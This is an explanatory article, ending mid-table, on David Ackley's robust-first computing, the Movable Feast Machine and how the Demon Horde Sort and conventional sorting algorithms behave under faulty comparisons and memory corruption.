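# David Ackley's Demon Horde Sort and Other Robust-First Algorithms

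## Why would anyone design a computation that tolerates wrong answers?

Robust-first computing is an approach to computer design in which engineers first make sure that a program keeps doing useful work while parts of the machine fail, then work on exact correctness and speed. David Ackley, who proposed it, has been an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of New Mexico since 2018 and previously worked on neural networks, artificial life and computer security. He has built several small programs to demonstrate the approach. The best known, the Demon Horde Sort, moves numbers roughly into order on a simulated grid with no central control.

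Ackley argues for a sort that gets the order only roughly right, even though exact and fast methods have existed for decades. His argument begins with how engineers made the first digital computers reliable.

### The bargain between hardware and software

An analog computer represents a quantity by a physical magnitude such as a voltage, so a small disturbance shifts the answer. A digital computer spreads the quantity over many wires, one bit per wire, and uses amplifiers to restore drifting signals to a clean 0 or 1. This takes far more hardware. According to Ackley's *Beyond efficiency* (2013), an analog machine of the period could work out how to aim an artillery piece with fewer than ten amplifiers, while early digital machines used thousands for similar work. The digital machines were more flexible, but much of their extra equipment was redundancy that made them more reliable.

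Programmers could then leave errors to the hardware engineers. But early computers were expensive and could do little, so programmers had to avoid waste, and they learned to write programs that were correct and fast. Ackley calls such programs CEO Software, for "Correctness and Efficiency Only". Programmers who write it assume that the hardware never errs. Ackley's lecture slides *Robustness in computer science* (2011) describe the arrangement as a Faustian bargain, in which hardware would be reliable and software efficient.

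In Ackley's view, efficiency removes the redundancy that robustness needs. A program that stores an intermediate result and reuses it saves time, but if the stored value is wrong, the error carries into every later step. A program that recomputed the value would have a chance to replace it. Tasks that share memory run faster together, but a fault in one can spread to the others. When each step of an algorithm accomplishes a lot, a wrong step can also do a lot of harm. In a thoroughly optimized system, a single fault could corrupt the machine's behaviour indefinitely. Ackley therefore treats efficiency and robustness as a trade-off, which programmers make without considering the robustness they give up.

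Ackley offers this as a pattern, and in the same essay he asks theorists for formal results on how the trade-off works. The pattern has at least one good precedent. In the 1990s Ackley and the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest proposed deliberately making copies of a program different, so that an attack on one copy would not work on all. Every version of the idea lost some efficiency, and it was hard to persuade people to adopt it. Today operating systems routinely randomize where programs sit in memory to get the same kind of protection.

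Robust-first computing extends the same tradeoff to software in general. In *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing*, Ackley, Cannon and Williams (2013) argue that robustness must "climb the computational stack toward the end users" instead of being left to the hardware. Ackley calls a whole system built this way best-effort computing. Neither its hardware nor its software guarantees a correct result, and each does as well as conditions allow. The goal is graceful degradation, in which output worsens gradually as faults increase instead of failing all at once.

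Best-effort computing also has users outside Ackley's circle. In *Trust, but Verify*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026) applied it to simulations of evolving organisms on a computer cluster, letting each processor run ahead without waiting for the rest. With 64 processes, the simulation kept 92% of its single-process efficiency, against 47% when the processors ran in step. However, two runs of the same program no longer give identical results. Results can also be biased, as in some evolutionary searches where candidates lose out just because they take longer to evaluate. The efficiency gains came from relaxed timing. For corrupted data, Moreno and colleagues keep the conventional remedy of detecting the bad value, which adds little overhead in digital systems, and treating it as lost. Their results therefore provide little evidence about Ackley's more radical idea that a program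 should tolerate wrong values it has not detected.

### Why the guarantee weakens as machines grow

CEO Software assumes hardware determinism, the guarantee that hardware either follows its logic flawlessly or stops, so that the same program and input always give the same output. Ackley (2016), in *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, argues that this guarantee cannot hold for a machine that keeps growing. Every real component has some small chance of making an error that nothing detects. As the machine gains components and runs longer, it eventually performs so many operations that an undetected error becomes likely.

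Suppose each operation has a chance p = 10⁻²⁰ of going wrong undetected and each processor performs r = 10⁹ operations a second. These figures are invented but generous. With N processors running for T seconds, the expected number of undetected errors is prNT. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−prNT), which is about 63% when the expected number is 1.

| Processors | Running time at which an undetected error is 63% likely |
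|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,200 years |
| 1,000 | about 3 years |
| 1 million | about 28 hours |
| 1 billion | 100 seconds |

If hardware becomes a thousand times more reliable, each of the times in the table moves down only one row. The argument applies to machines that people keep enlarging after the design is settled. Ackley grants that it has no force for a machine whose maximum size is known in advance, because designers can make the parts as reliable as that size requires.

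In large computing clusters, processors already produce wrong results with no sign of a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of these faults in language model training, cites Meta's record of six unplanned interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). That is one for every 3.5 million processor-hours, or nearly 400 years of a single GPU's work. Someone with one GPU would probably never see the problem, but at the same rate a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption every day and a half. The count includes only the corruptions that somebody noticed.

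Stopping the machine when a fault is detected, as determinism requires, also becomes wasteful at large scale. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run of that size suffers a failure every 18 minutes. If all the processors must halt and restart together, recovery takes up to 10 of those minutes, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. They divided the cluster into replicas so that the healthy ones could continue while a damaged one recovered, which raised the useful share to 80%. This is closer to Ackley's approach, but it handles only failures that the system detects.

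In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann, who gave his name to the standard design of a processor running instructions stored in memory, predicted a new "logic of automata". Existing logic dealt only with whether a chain of steps leads to a result. The new logic would also have to account for the number of steps, since each adds a chance of failure, and allow for malfunction in every operation. Ackley cites the prediction as support, and it does show that concern about the scaling problem is neither new nor peculiar to him. But it has done badly as a forecast. Ackley himself observes that hardware determinism remains almost unchallenged some 65 years later.

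### The Movable Feast Machine

Ackley and Cannon (2011), in *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability*, set out to design a computer that can be enlarged without limit and without redesign, a property called indefinite scalability. Its owners may run out of money, land or electricity, but the design itself must never limit the machine's size. They presented the paper at a workshop on operating systems, where it won a prize for "Most Outrageous Opinion".

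This rules out much ordinary engineering. The current Internet addressing scheme allows more than 10³⁸ addresses and still fails the test, because the number is finite. Ackley defends this strictness by arguing that built-in limits tend to bring other liabilities. A system of unique names, for instance, needs some authority to issue them and look them up, and an impostor can forge them. A central clock fails because its signal cannot travel faster than light. The whole machine cannot start up at once either, since people will be using parts of it before they finish building the rest. High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine* also lists efficient long-distance communication among the sacrifices. In many conventional networks, the number of hops between two computers grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. On a flat grid where each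 unit communicates with its neighbours, it grows with distance, so a machine with a hundred times as many units takes about ten times as many hops to cross.

The Movable Feast Machine (MFM) is the design that meets these conditions. Ackley and his collaborators have run it mostly in simulation. Each of its identical tiles is a small conventional computer connected only to the tiles beside it. Every tile runs the same control program, which treats the tile's working memory as one patch of a much larger two-dimensional grid. Each square of the grid, called a site, is either empty or holds one atom, a small packet of data that includes a code for the atom's type. Atoms can move from site to site. A programmer builds everything from atoms of different types, instead of relying on fixed places for a processor and memory as in a conventional computer.

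All change on the grid happens in small steps called events. The control program picks a site at random, and the patch of grid around it becomes the event window. If the window includes sites that a neighbouring tile also tracks, the tile must first obtain a lock so that the two don't change the same sites at once. The tile then runs a short function selected by the type code of the central atom. The function may read and rewrite anything in the window but nothing outside it. When it finishes, the tile sends any changes near the border to its neighbour and picks another site.

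The MFM keeps the conventional guarantee of deterministic execution, one instruction after another, only within an event, which is very short and covers a very small area. Between events, other events may rearrange an atom's window or a hardware fault may scramble it, so a programmer has to write each function to inspect its surroundings afresh.

The MFM has no global clock, so it measures elapsed time in average events per site (AEPS), the total number of events divided by the number of sites. On a grid of 10,000 sites, 100 AEPS means a million events. If every site is equally likely to be picked, about 37% of them will have had no event after 1 AEPS, while others will have had two or three.

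The smallest complete example is a program that Ackley calls the Fork Bomb. He wrote it in ulam, a programming language for such machines that *Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* (2015) introduced. Apart from declarations it has one line:

`ew[1] = ew[0];`

Here `ew` is the event window, `ew[0]` is the site at its centre, and `ew[1]` is an adjacent site, which the system chooses at random for each event. On a grid that is empty except for a single Fork Bomb atom, most events fall on empty sites and change nothing. Eventually one falls on the atom, the line runs, and a copy appears on an adjacent site. The next event on either atom may put a copy on another empty site or overwrite the other atom. Before long the interior of the patch is full and only atoms on its edge can enlarge it.

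The program is robust in a crude way. If someone erases a block of Fork Bombs, the survivors around the gap refill it. But the program also overwrites any other atom it touches. A small event window limits the damage one bad event can do, but later events can still spread that damage, so useful MFM programs need a way to restrain their own atoms.

### Hasn't error correction solved this already?

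Ordinary computers seldom give wrong sums, and the theory of how to get reliable results from unreliable parts goes back to von Neumann too. Ackley goes through the construction, which dates from 1952. Send each signal along three lines in place of one, and let a voting component output whatever the majority of the lines carry. Suppose that each line is wrong with probability η and that the voter itself fails with probability ε. The output is wrong if the voter fails or if at least two lines are wrong together, and the chance of that is at most about ε + 3η². Voting helps whenever

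ε + 3η² < η.

With lines that are wrong 1% of the time and a voter that fails 0.1% of the time, the error falls from 1% to about 0.13%. Since η − 3η² is at most 1/12, by this estimate the scheme needs a voter that fails less than about 8% of the time. *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, draws the natural conclusion that if designers can build better gates out of worse ones, they can make errors rare enough to ignore. It adds that von Neumann may have dropped his own prediction by the time he published the result in 1956.

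The 3η² term is small only if the three lines fail independently, and Ackley objects that real faults often come in bursts or other patterns. Asking a mistaken person for directions three times does not improve the directions. Hostile faults are worse because an attacker can target the same weak point repeatedly. Some attackers use lasers or X-rays to force errors in a chip.

Recent evidence from large clusters supports his point about correlation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that silent corruption gets past error-correcting codes, the extra check bits that protect data in memory. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes this to circuits that the codes do not cover. If an arithmetic unit produces a wrong sum, the codes protect that wrong sum once it is in memory. The faults also cluster. On a training job with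 about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from silent corruption and related numerical trouble and traced them all to seven servers, so a calculation repeated on one of those servers might well have gone wrong both times.

However, the way Meta's engineers then found the faulty servers counts against Ackley. They ran the same training steps repeatedly, compared the results, and picked out the servers whose answers differed. This works only because healthy hardware gives the same output for the same input, so the engineers relied on the determinism that Ackley wants to abandon. The method is slow (some of the investigations took days), and it does little against an attacker who exploits a flaw common to every machine. Ackley's own claim about security is modest. He compares the benefit to that of sanitation for public health, which lowers the general rate of disease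 without curing any particular person.

Until someone finds the bad server, its wrong results go into whatever program is running, and the harm they do depends heavily on how that program works. Ackley measured how much the harm varies using three textbook sorting algorithms and a deck of cards.

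## What happens to ordinary sorting algorithms when comparisons fail?

Most sorting programs compare items two at a time, and programmers usually prefer the ones that need the fewest comparisons. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, moves smaller items to its left and larger items to its right, then does the same within each part. Merge sort sorts each half of the list separately, then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is too slow for long lists. Ackley sorted a billion items on a laptop in under ten minutes with quicksort, and he estimates that bubble sort would need years.

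### A deck of cards and an unreliable comparison

In *Beyond efficiency* Ackley compared quicksort, merge sort and bubble sort by having each sort a shuffled deck of 52 cards. He used stock versions of the first two and wrote the bubble sort himself, without optimizing it. Each program relied on a separate component to determine which of two cards was larger. On 10% of comparisons the component gave a random answer, sometimes reporting that two different cards were equal. Some random answers were right by chance, so only about 5% of all answers were wrong.

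Ackley scored each result by its positional error, the sum of every card's distance from its correct position. A correct deck scores 0 and a reversed deck scores 52²/2, or 1,352. A more useful baseline is a shuffled deck, which scores 901 on average. *Sorting by Swaps with Noisy Comparisons* (Gavenčiak, Geissmann and Lengler, 2018) gives the general formula for n items in random order as (n² − 1)/3.

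Over 1,000 shuffles, bubble sort made far smaller errors than quicksort or merge sort. Ackley published the result as a bar chart without exact figures, but Beechly (2025) repeated the test in the sorting library *tensort* and got average errors of 202 for quicksort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort. The two fast algorithms removed about 78% of the disorder in a shuffled deck, while bubble sort removed more than 99%.

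Ackley's explanation is that bubble sort repeats its comparisons, which repairs many mistakes, and moves items only one place at a time, which limits the harm from the rest. In merge sort, by contrast, a single wrong comparison can put an item several places off. Suppose merge sort has correctly sorted the two halves of a list into 1 2 3 8 and 4 5 6 7. It takes 1, 2 and 3 from the first half, then compares 8 with 4. If that comparison wrongly ranks 8 as smaller, 8 goes next. The first half is now empty, so merge sort appends the second half without another comparison and returns 1 2 3 8 4 5 6 7. The 8 is four places out of position and four other numbers are each one place off, for a positional error of 8.

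Bubble sort can recover from the same wrong answer. Given the list 1 2 3 8 4 5 6 7, it leaves the 8 where it is on the first pass. On the second pass it compares 8 with 4 again, gets the right answer, and carries the 8 to the end. If a wrong answer makes it swap two neighbours that were in order, the positional error rises by only 2, and the next pass usually swaps them back. Mistakes on the last pass remain. Each pass makes 51 comparisons and gets about two wrong, so the last pass alone would account for most of the positional error of 4 that Beechly measured.

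This repair depends on the program being unoptimized. Many versions of bubble sort stop after a pass that makes no swaps. Such a version would have stopped after the first pass here, with the 8 still four places from its correct position.

Quicksort resembles merge sort in this respect. A wrong answer about the pivot puts an item on the wrong side, and no later comparison brings it back across. Alonso, Chassaing and colleagues, in *Sorting with Unreliable Comparisons*, proved that if each comparison is wrong with a small probability p, the number of pairs that end up in the wrong order grows as n²p. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) gives a more exact count for small p,

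p(n² + 3n − 2(n + 1)Hₙ),

where Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For a deck and p = 0.05 that comes to about 119 reversed pairs. Quicksort makes about 273 comparisons on a deck, of which 14 or so would be wrong, so each wrong answer reverses nearly nine pairs. The positional error always lies between the number of reversed pairs and twice that number. The formula therefore predicts an error between 119 and 238, and Beechly's 202 fits.

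### Does bubble sort win by design or by doing more work?

The blog Entropic Thoughts calls Ackley's explanation "just not true" and argues that there is a much simpler one. The number of comparisons is an obvious candidate. If bubble sort makes one full pass for each card, it makes 52 × 51 = 2,652 comparisons, around ten times as many as either of the other two algorithms. Merge sort averages about 234.

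Ackley found that quicksort and merge sort became competitive when he made each comparison six times and took the most common answer. If errors are independent and half of the ties go the wrong way, this cuts the rate of wrong answers from 5% to about 0.1%. Merge sort then needs about 1,400 comparisons and quicksort about 1,640, both well below bubble sort's total. Making each comparison seven times would prevent ties and cut the error rate to about 0.02%, still with fewer comparisons than bubble sort.

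The gap widens on longer lists. For 2,048 items, merge sort needs about 20,000 comparisons and bubble sort needs 4.2 million. Merge sort could repeat every comparison 15 times, for a total of 300,000, and return a perfectly sorted list in more than 99% of runs. So if errors are independent, bubble sort does better because it makes more comparisons, though it uses them inefficiently.

Ackley dismissed the repeated votes as a "cheap hack" that suits only one kind of fault, since real faults often come in bursts. He ran a second test in which the component also had a sticky output, repeating its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, quicksort's to over 550 and merge sort's to over 650, which is more than 70% of the way to a random order. Voting helped much less than before, and quicksort and merge sort still had errors above 250 with best-of-six voting.

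Votes taken one after another are very vulnerable to this fault. In one vote out of 16, the first four answers are all copies of the component's last answer before the vote, and they form a majority of the six. Bubble sort returns to a pair of neighbours only after about 50 other comparisons, by which time the old answer has almost certainly gone. This is an advantage of its design, but Ackley's test does not show how much of it comes from spacing out the repeats and how much from the short moves.

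Bubble sort has no such advantage if the fault is permanent. Suppose the component ranks 8 below 4 on every pass. In the list 1 2 3 8 4 5 6 7, the 8 never gets past the 4, and bubble sort returns the same wrong order as merge sort did. Ackley's example of the mistaken person giving directions describes this kind of fault.

### Can a sort be both fast and robust?

Sorting has several formal results of the kind Ackley asked for. Gavenčiak and colleagues studied a program that repeatedly picks two positions at random and swaps the items if a noisy comparison indicates that they are in the wrong order. If it may compare only neighbours, the number of reversed pairs takes about n² steps to settle at a level proportional to n. If it may compare any two positions, their experiments suggest it settles in about n log n steps, but its positional error stays at p(n² − 1)/6 or more.

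This supports Ackley's view of short moves. But the program acts on one comparison result at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones. Algorithms that combine several results before acting can do much better.

If errors are independent, so that asking again gives a fresh chance of a right answer, the simplest remedy is to repeat each comparison about log n times. That raises the cost of a fast sort from about n log n comparisons to n log² n. In 1994 Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal removed the extra factor. Their method inserts items one by one into a sorted list, using a search that can step back when later answers contradict earlier ones. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, then found the exact cost for long lists, which is n log₂ n comparisons multiplied by

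1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

Here I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information, in bits, that one noisy answer carries. The first term accounts for the comparisons needed to work out the order from such answers, and the second roughly for those needed to check every pair of neighbours in the result. The sum is about 2.28 at p = 0.1 and about 1.66 at the 5% rate of the card test. Sorting with error-free comparisons takes about n log₂ n of them, so at the 5% rate, sorting a long list perfectly with near certainty takes about two thirds more comparisons than an ordinary fast sort.

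Persistent errors are harder to handle because repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. No algorithm can then reliably recover the exact order of a long list, since only a direct comparison can show which of two adjacent items comes first, and that comparison may be wrong. In *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) looked instead for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. They proved that, with high probability, the items' total distance from their correct positions is at most proportional to n, the length of the list, and each item is at most a constant multiple of log n places from its correct position.

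Their algorithm was far too slow to use. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) report in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that the original analysis bounds its running time by a power of n whose exponent is around 270,000 at p = 0.1. Their own algorithm, RiffleSort, gets the same accuracy in about n log n time as long as p is below 1/4. It adds items in batches that each double the length of the list. It searches for the approximate place of each new item, inserts the whole batch, then re-sorts locally to undo the disorder this causes. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) had already proved that no algorithm can make either the total error or the largest error grow more slowly.

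Efficiency and robustness therefore conflict much less in sorting than the card test suggests. A carefully designed algorithm can run within a constant factor of quicksort's speed and still come close to the right order. But both sets of proofs assume that a mistake on one pair doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. A sticky comparator breaks that assumption, so Ackley's point about bursts still holds.

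### Which mistakes matter most?

Four years before Ackley's essay, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) tested much the same idea in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*. They were interested in sports tournaments and evolutionary algorithms, where each comparison is a match or a simulation and the better side sometimes loses. They suspected that slow sorting algorithms would cope better because they make more redundant comparisons. They sorted lists of 10 to 200 random numbers between 0 and 100, adding random noise to both numbers before each comparison. This made errors likely only between close values, so they did less damage than those of Ackley's component, which might rank an ace above or below any other card.

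The results only partly supported the hypothesis. On 50 numbers with 10% noise, merge sort was faster and more accurate than selection sort and insertion sort. Bubble sort was more accurate than merge sort, but a round robin was more accurate than bubble sort and used fewer comparisons. A round robin compares every pair of items once and ranks the items by their wins. A wrong answer moves one win from one item to another and doesn't affect later comparisons. Because the round robin never compares a pair twice, its accuracy is the same whether or not errors are persistent.

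Insertion sort does not fit Ackley's explanation well. In its usual form, it moves items one place at a time, as bubble sort does, but it stops moving a new item as soon as one comparison indicates that the item is in place. A wrong comparison can leave a small number near the end, and later small numbers then stop behind it. Short moves help little if the program never rechecks them. This is consistent with a simulation with 100 numbers in *Which sorting algorithm is most robust to noisy comparisons?* (anirudhajith, 2025), where bubble sort and two other slow algorithms did best, merge sort and quicksort came next, and insertion sort came last.

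In *Comparison Criticality in Sorting Algorithms*, Jones and Ackley (2014) studied individual comparisons within an algorithm rather than ranking whole algorithms. They defined a comparison's criticality as the damage expected if it fails. They found that even in familiar algorithms some comparisons are more critical than others, and that the ranking can change with how error is measured.

When merge sort is run on the list 1 8 2 3 4 5 6 7, the wrong answer described earlier, in the final merge, produces a positional error of 8. If the first comparison, of 1 with 8, goes wrong instead, merge sort treats 8 1 as a sorted pair and can't output the 1 until it has output the 8. Even if every later answer is right, the result is 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 1, with a positional error of 14. By this measure the early comparison is more critical. But counting only the places where a number is followed by a smaller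 one gives one fault in each result, so by that measure the two errors are equally bad.

Jones (2018) applied the idea in *Criticality Assessments for Improving Algorithmic Robustness*, a dissertation that Ackley supervised. Jones assumed that engineers can fully protect the operations a program needs in order to finish, but not those that affect only the quality of its output. The remaining protection should then go where failures would do the most harm. For two methods of multiplying matrices, moving failures to less harmful places reduced the error in the output by 38% to 63%, with almost the same number of failures. This approach keeps efficient algorithms and accepts imperfect results, but it requires some control over where failures happen. The dissertation also found that efficient sorting algorithms are less robust at large scale than inefficient ones.

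### A sort built for bad comparisons

Beechly wrote the tensort library to see whether a sort could approach bubble sort's robustness in about n log n time without simply repeating comparisons. The basic algorithm, Tensort, shuffles the list, divides it into small groups and bubble-sorts each one. It then sorts copies of the groups' largest items in the same way, level by level, until it finds the largest item overall. It removes that item, re-sorts the groups that contained it, and continues. Bubble sort's slowness matters little here because it only sorts short lists.

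A variant called Robustsort uses groups of three at the lowest level and sorts each group with two different algorithms. If their results differ, a third algorithm determines the order. In the "magic" version, the third algorithm reruns two methods until their results match, which resembles the repetition that Ackley called a hack. Beechly tested all of these with a comparator that gave a random answer 10% of the time.

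| Algorithm | Positional error, 52 cards | Positional error, 2,048 items | Time, 2,048 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | 202 | 269,252 | 0.002 s |
| Merge sort | 201 | 319,199 | 0.003 s |
| Bubble sort | 4 | 707 | 67 s |
| Tensort | 51 | 34,223 | 0.057 s |
| Robustsort | 11 | 18,025 | 0.039 s |
| Magic Robustsort | 1 | 3,255 | 0.047 s |

A random order of 2,048 items would have an error score of about 1.4 million. Magic Robustsort removes nearly all of that error and runs more than a thousand times faster than bubble sort. It is a good compromise, but merge sort with 15 votes per comparison should take about as long and leave almost no error. Neither result holds for sticky faults. When Beechly repeated Ackley's second test, merge sort's error was 747 and bubble sort's was 97. The best version of Robustsort scored 292, so having two algorithms check each other helps less when both use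 the same stuck component.

In the card tests, only comparisons fail; no card disappears, and the program never loses its place. Ma (1994), in *Fault-Tolerant Sorting Networks*, studied a worse fault, in which a failing comparator can also replace one of its two items with a copy of the other. Ma proved that a fixed network needs on the order of n log² n comparators to survive such faults, so robustness takes more comparators when a fault can destroy data. Physical faults can also occur outside comparisons. Lunardi, Quinn and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental and Analytical Analysis of Sorting Algorithms Error Criticality for HPC*, put GPUs in a neutron beam at Los Alamos and measured errors in quicksort, merge sort and radix sort. Radix sort sorts by digits and never compares two items, so a model of bad comparisons cannot account for its errors. Beechly grants that Ackley's Demon Horde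 Sort is more truly robust than Tensort because it can withstand many kinds of trouble besides a bad comparator.

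## How does the Demon Horde Sort work, and how much damage can it take?

The Demon Horde Sort (DHS) puts a continuous stream of numbers roughly in order as they cross a channel on the MFM grid. Its name alludes to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones. DHS is one of the oldest MFM programs, and Ackley and Cannon included a version in their 2011 workshop paper, which High Scalability quotes as offering "robust stochastic sorting by movable self-replicating programs". Later that year, in *Homeostatic Architectures for Robust Spatial Computing*, Ackley and Williams (2011) used sorting to show how a program could regulate itself, as a body regulates its temperature.

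Emitters at the east end of the channel release Data atoms, each holding a random 32-bit number. Sorter atoms carry the Data atoms west, shifting small numbers north and large numbers south. By the time absorbers at the west end remove the Data atoms, their numbers are roughly in order from north to south.

A Sorter cannot read the whole stream, so it stores the last number it moved and compares the next one with it. According to Ackley, when a Sorter is about to carry a Data atom west, it also tries to shift the atom north if the atom's number is smaller than the stored one, or south if it is larger. The Sorter then replaces the stored number with the new one. It can therefore compare two numbers that were never in the same event window.

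Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99, and a Sorter in the middle of the channel has 50 in memory. It then handles five numbers:

| Number handled | Number in memory | Shift | Right direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 50 | South | Yes |
| 31 | 72 | North | Yes |
| 44 | 31 | South | No |
| 8 | 44 | North | Yes |
| 15 | 8 | South | No |

The 15 goes south only because it came after an even smaller number. If the stored number is a random one from the stream, a 15 goes south about 15% of the time, so the Sorters that handle it later will usually shift it north. A single shift is weak evidence of where a number belongs, and the sorted order comes from many shifts.

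DonHopkins, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, calls the result a "sorting gas". Most MFM atoms move at random to adjacent sites, much as gas molecules do, and the Sorters bias that movement.

### How the channel keeps its Sorters

Faults can destroy Sorters, so the DHS needs a supply of new ones. Sorters make them by converting atoms of a type called Res. A Dynamic Regulator, or DReg, creates Res atoms and deletes surplus atoms of every kind, without counting anything.

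The DReg's rule is in antonthefirst's *crash-causing compute shader*, an independent version of several MFM programs for graphics processors. At each event, the DReg checks one adjacent site at random. If the site is empty, the DReg has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating another DReg and otherwise a 1 in 200 chance of creating a Res. It then moves into the empty site and leaves any new atom behind. If the site is occupied, the DReg deletes another DReg about 11% of the time and any other atom 1% of the time. After a deletion, it moves into the cleared site.

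These probabilities determine how crowded the grid becomes. Let e be the share of sites that are empty, d the share holding DRegs and s the share holding anything else. If the atoms are well mixed and nothing else adds or removes them, creation balances deletion when

0.001e = 0.109d and 0.005e ≈ 0.01s.

About two thirds of the sites are then empty, one third hold other atoms, and 0.6% hold DRegs. When Sorters disappear, the DRegs encounter more empty sites and create more Res. When atoms crowd the channel, the DRegs delete more of them.

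DRegs are so rare that an atom would last around 16,000 AEPS on average before one deleted it. A Sorter has an event about once per AEPS. Ackley notes that DRegs work so slowly that a programmer can ignore them except when thinking about long-term behaviour. But the DReg rule makes no exception for Data atoms, so if the DHS uses it unchanged, a DReg will occasionally delete one of the numbers being sorted.

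### Why the output is only roughly sorted

Ackley says the DHS doesn't sort correctly. One reason is that the width of the channel limits its resolution. In a channel 40 rows wide, even a perfect run would leave each row with a fortieth of the range, or about 107 million possible values, and numbers in the same row leave in no particular order.

The other physical limit is the length of the channel. If each stored number is a random one from the stream, the Sorters shift a number larger than 60% of the stream south 60% of the time and north 40%. With shifts of one row, it drifts south by an average of 0.2 rows per move. After 25 moves it will be about 5 rows south of its starting point, with a standard deviation of 4.9 rows, and after 100 moves about 20 rows south, with a standard deviation of 9.8. A longer channel gives a better order because the drift grows in proportion to the number of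 moves, while the random scatter grows only with its square root.

The drift weakens once a number reaches rows where the Sorters have been handling numbers of similar size. A wider channel gives finer resolution, but numbers must travel further to reach their rows. This fits Ackley's observation that quality generally improves as the channel gets longer relative to its width.

Ackley also argues that the task has no single correct answer, because the emitters release numbers at unpredictable times and even the largest number in the stream is not well defined at any given moment. This is a fair description of the stream, but Ackley chose that task. A fixed list has a correct order, and a conventional program could collect a batch from the stream and sort it exactly.

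### Flipping bits until the sorter fails

Ackley and colleagues tested the DHS in 2013 by corrupting the grid's memory while the sort ran. HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Robust-first computing* reproduces their account. Each simulated fault flipped one to eight of the 64 bits at a random site. They repeated the test with different fault rates and channel lengths.

The DHS tolerated at least 10 such corruptions per million events with essentially no visible loss of performance. Above about 50 per million, it consistently failed. Longer channels sorted better but were no more robust. Ackley and colleagues judged the sorter's performance perhaps "just adequate" and its robustness "quite impressive".

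At 10 corruptions per million events, the average site is corrupted once every 100,000 AEPS. A grid of 10,000 sites, which would hold 80 kilobytes of data, would have a fault somewhere every 10 AEPS. Few conventional programs would work for long if their data were corrupted at that rate.

A fault's effect depends on which bits it flips. If it changes a Sorter's stored number, the Sorter may make one bad comparison, but the next number it moves replaces the bad value. If it changes the number in a Data atom, the Sorters move the altered number towards its new place. The output can still look well sorted, so a test of order alone would miss this damage. A fault in the type code is more serious because it can turn an atom into a different kind of atom.

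The collapse more likely comes from accumulating damage than from bad comparisons or direct hits on the numbers. At 50 corruptions per million events, a Sorter that moves a number every 10 AEPS would use a corrupted stored value only about once in 2,000 comparisons. Bubble sort still did well in Ackley's card test, where one answer in 20 was wrong. Direct hits are also too rare to explain the collapse, since a number that spends 1,000 AEPS in the channel has about a 5% chance of being hit.

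The DReg rule suggests how that could happen. Suppose every corruption leaves a useless atom that only a DReg can remove. Let h be the chance of a corruption per event and J the share of sites filled with this debris. The debris stops growing when

h(1 − J) = 0.01dJ.

DRegs multiply only into empty sites, so as debris fills the grid, there are fewer DRegs to clear it. Combining this equation with the earlier balances, and letting corruptions also destroy DRegs and other working atoms, gives 16% debris at 10 corruptions per million events and 45% at 30. Above about 48, no stable balance exists and debris fills the grid.

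That is very close to the measured threshold, but the match is probably partly luck. Many corruptions would only change a number, and the 2013 simulation may have used different probabilities. Still, the calculation suggests why longer channels didn't help. A longer channel has more DRegs but also more sites to be hit, so the balance between damage and repair at each site stays the same.

The experiment corrupted only the contents of sites. Each tile stores the code for every type of atom separately, and the simulated faults did not affect it. The faults were also random and independent, so the experiment does not show that the DHS would survive the bursts and hostile attacks that concerned Ackley. He later tested more concentrated damage on another MFM program, a data switch, by resetting whole tiles.

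The figures also cannot be compared with those for ordinary sorting algorithms. Ackley's card test used much milder faults and did not include the DHS. Beechly deliberately avoided learning much about the DHS while designing the tensort algorithms. A fair comparison would test the DHS and a conventional sorter with the same numbers, faults and amount of hardware, and would count lost and altered numbers as well as misplaced ones.

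### What makes the design robust

Three features of the DHS probably account for most of its robustness. As in bubble sort, numbers move only a short distance at a time, so later Sorters can reverse a wrong move. The Sorters are interchangeable, and a new one has a number to compare with as soon as it has moved its first Data atom. The sort also has no central list or counter that a fault could corrupt, and its later stages can work even if earlier ones went wrong.

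Other researchers have tested parts of this design separately. In *Embedding Parallel Computation in a Stochastic Mesh Network*, Orhai adapted insertion sort to a network without central control, as a simplified model of how cells arrange themselves in a developing organism. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) had a similar biological aim and measured what happens when some elements are defective.

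They sorted lists of 100 numbers in which each number, or "cell", ran its own copy of the rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps with a neighbour if the two are out of order. In their selection sort, each cell has a target position, initially the far left, and swaps with the cell there if its own number is smaller. They then froze some of the cells. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can still swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is.

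Zhang and colleagues counted the places in the final list where a number was out of order with its neighbour, averaged over 100 runs:

| Frozen cells | Bubble sort, movable | Selection sort, movable | Bubble sort, immovable | Selection sort, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
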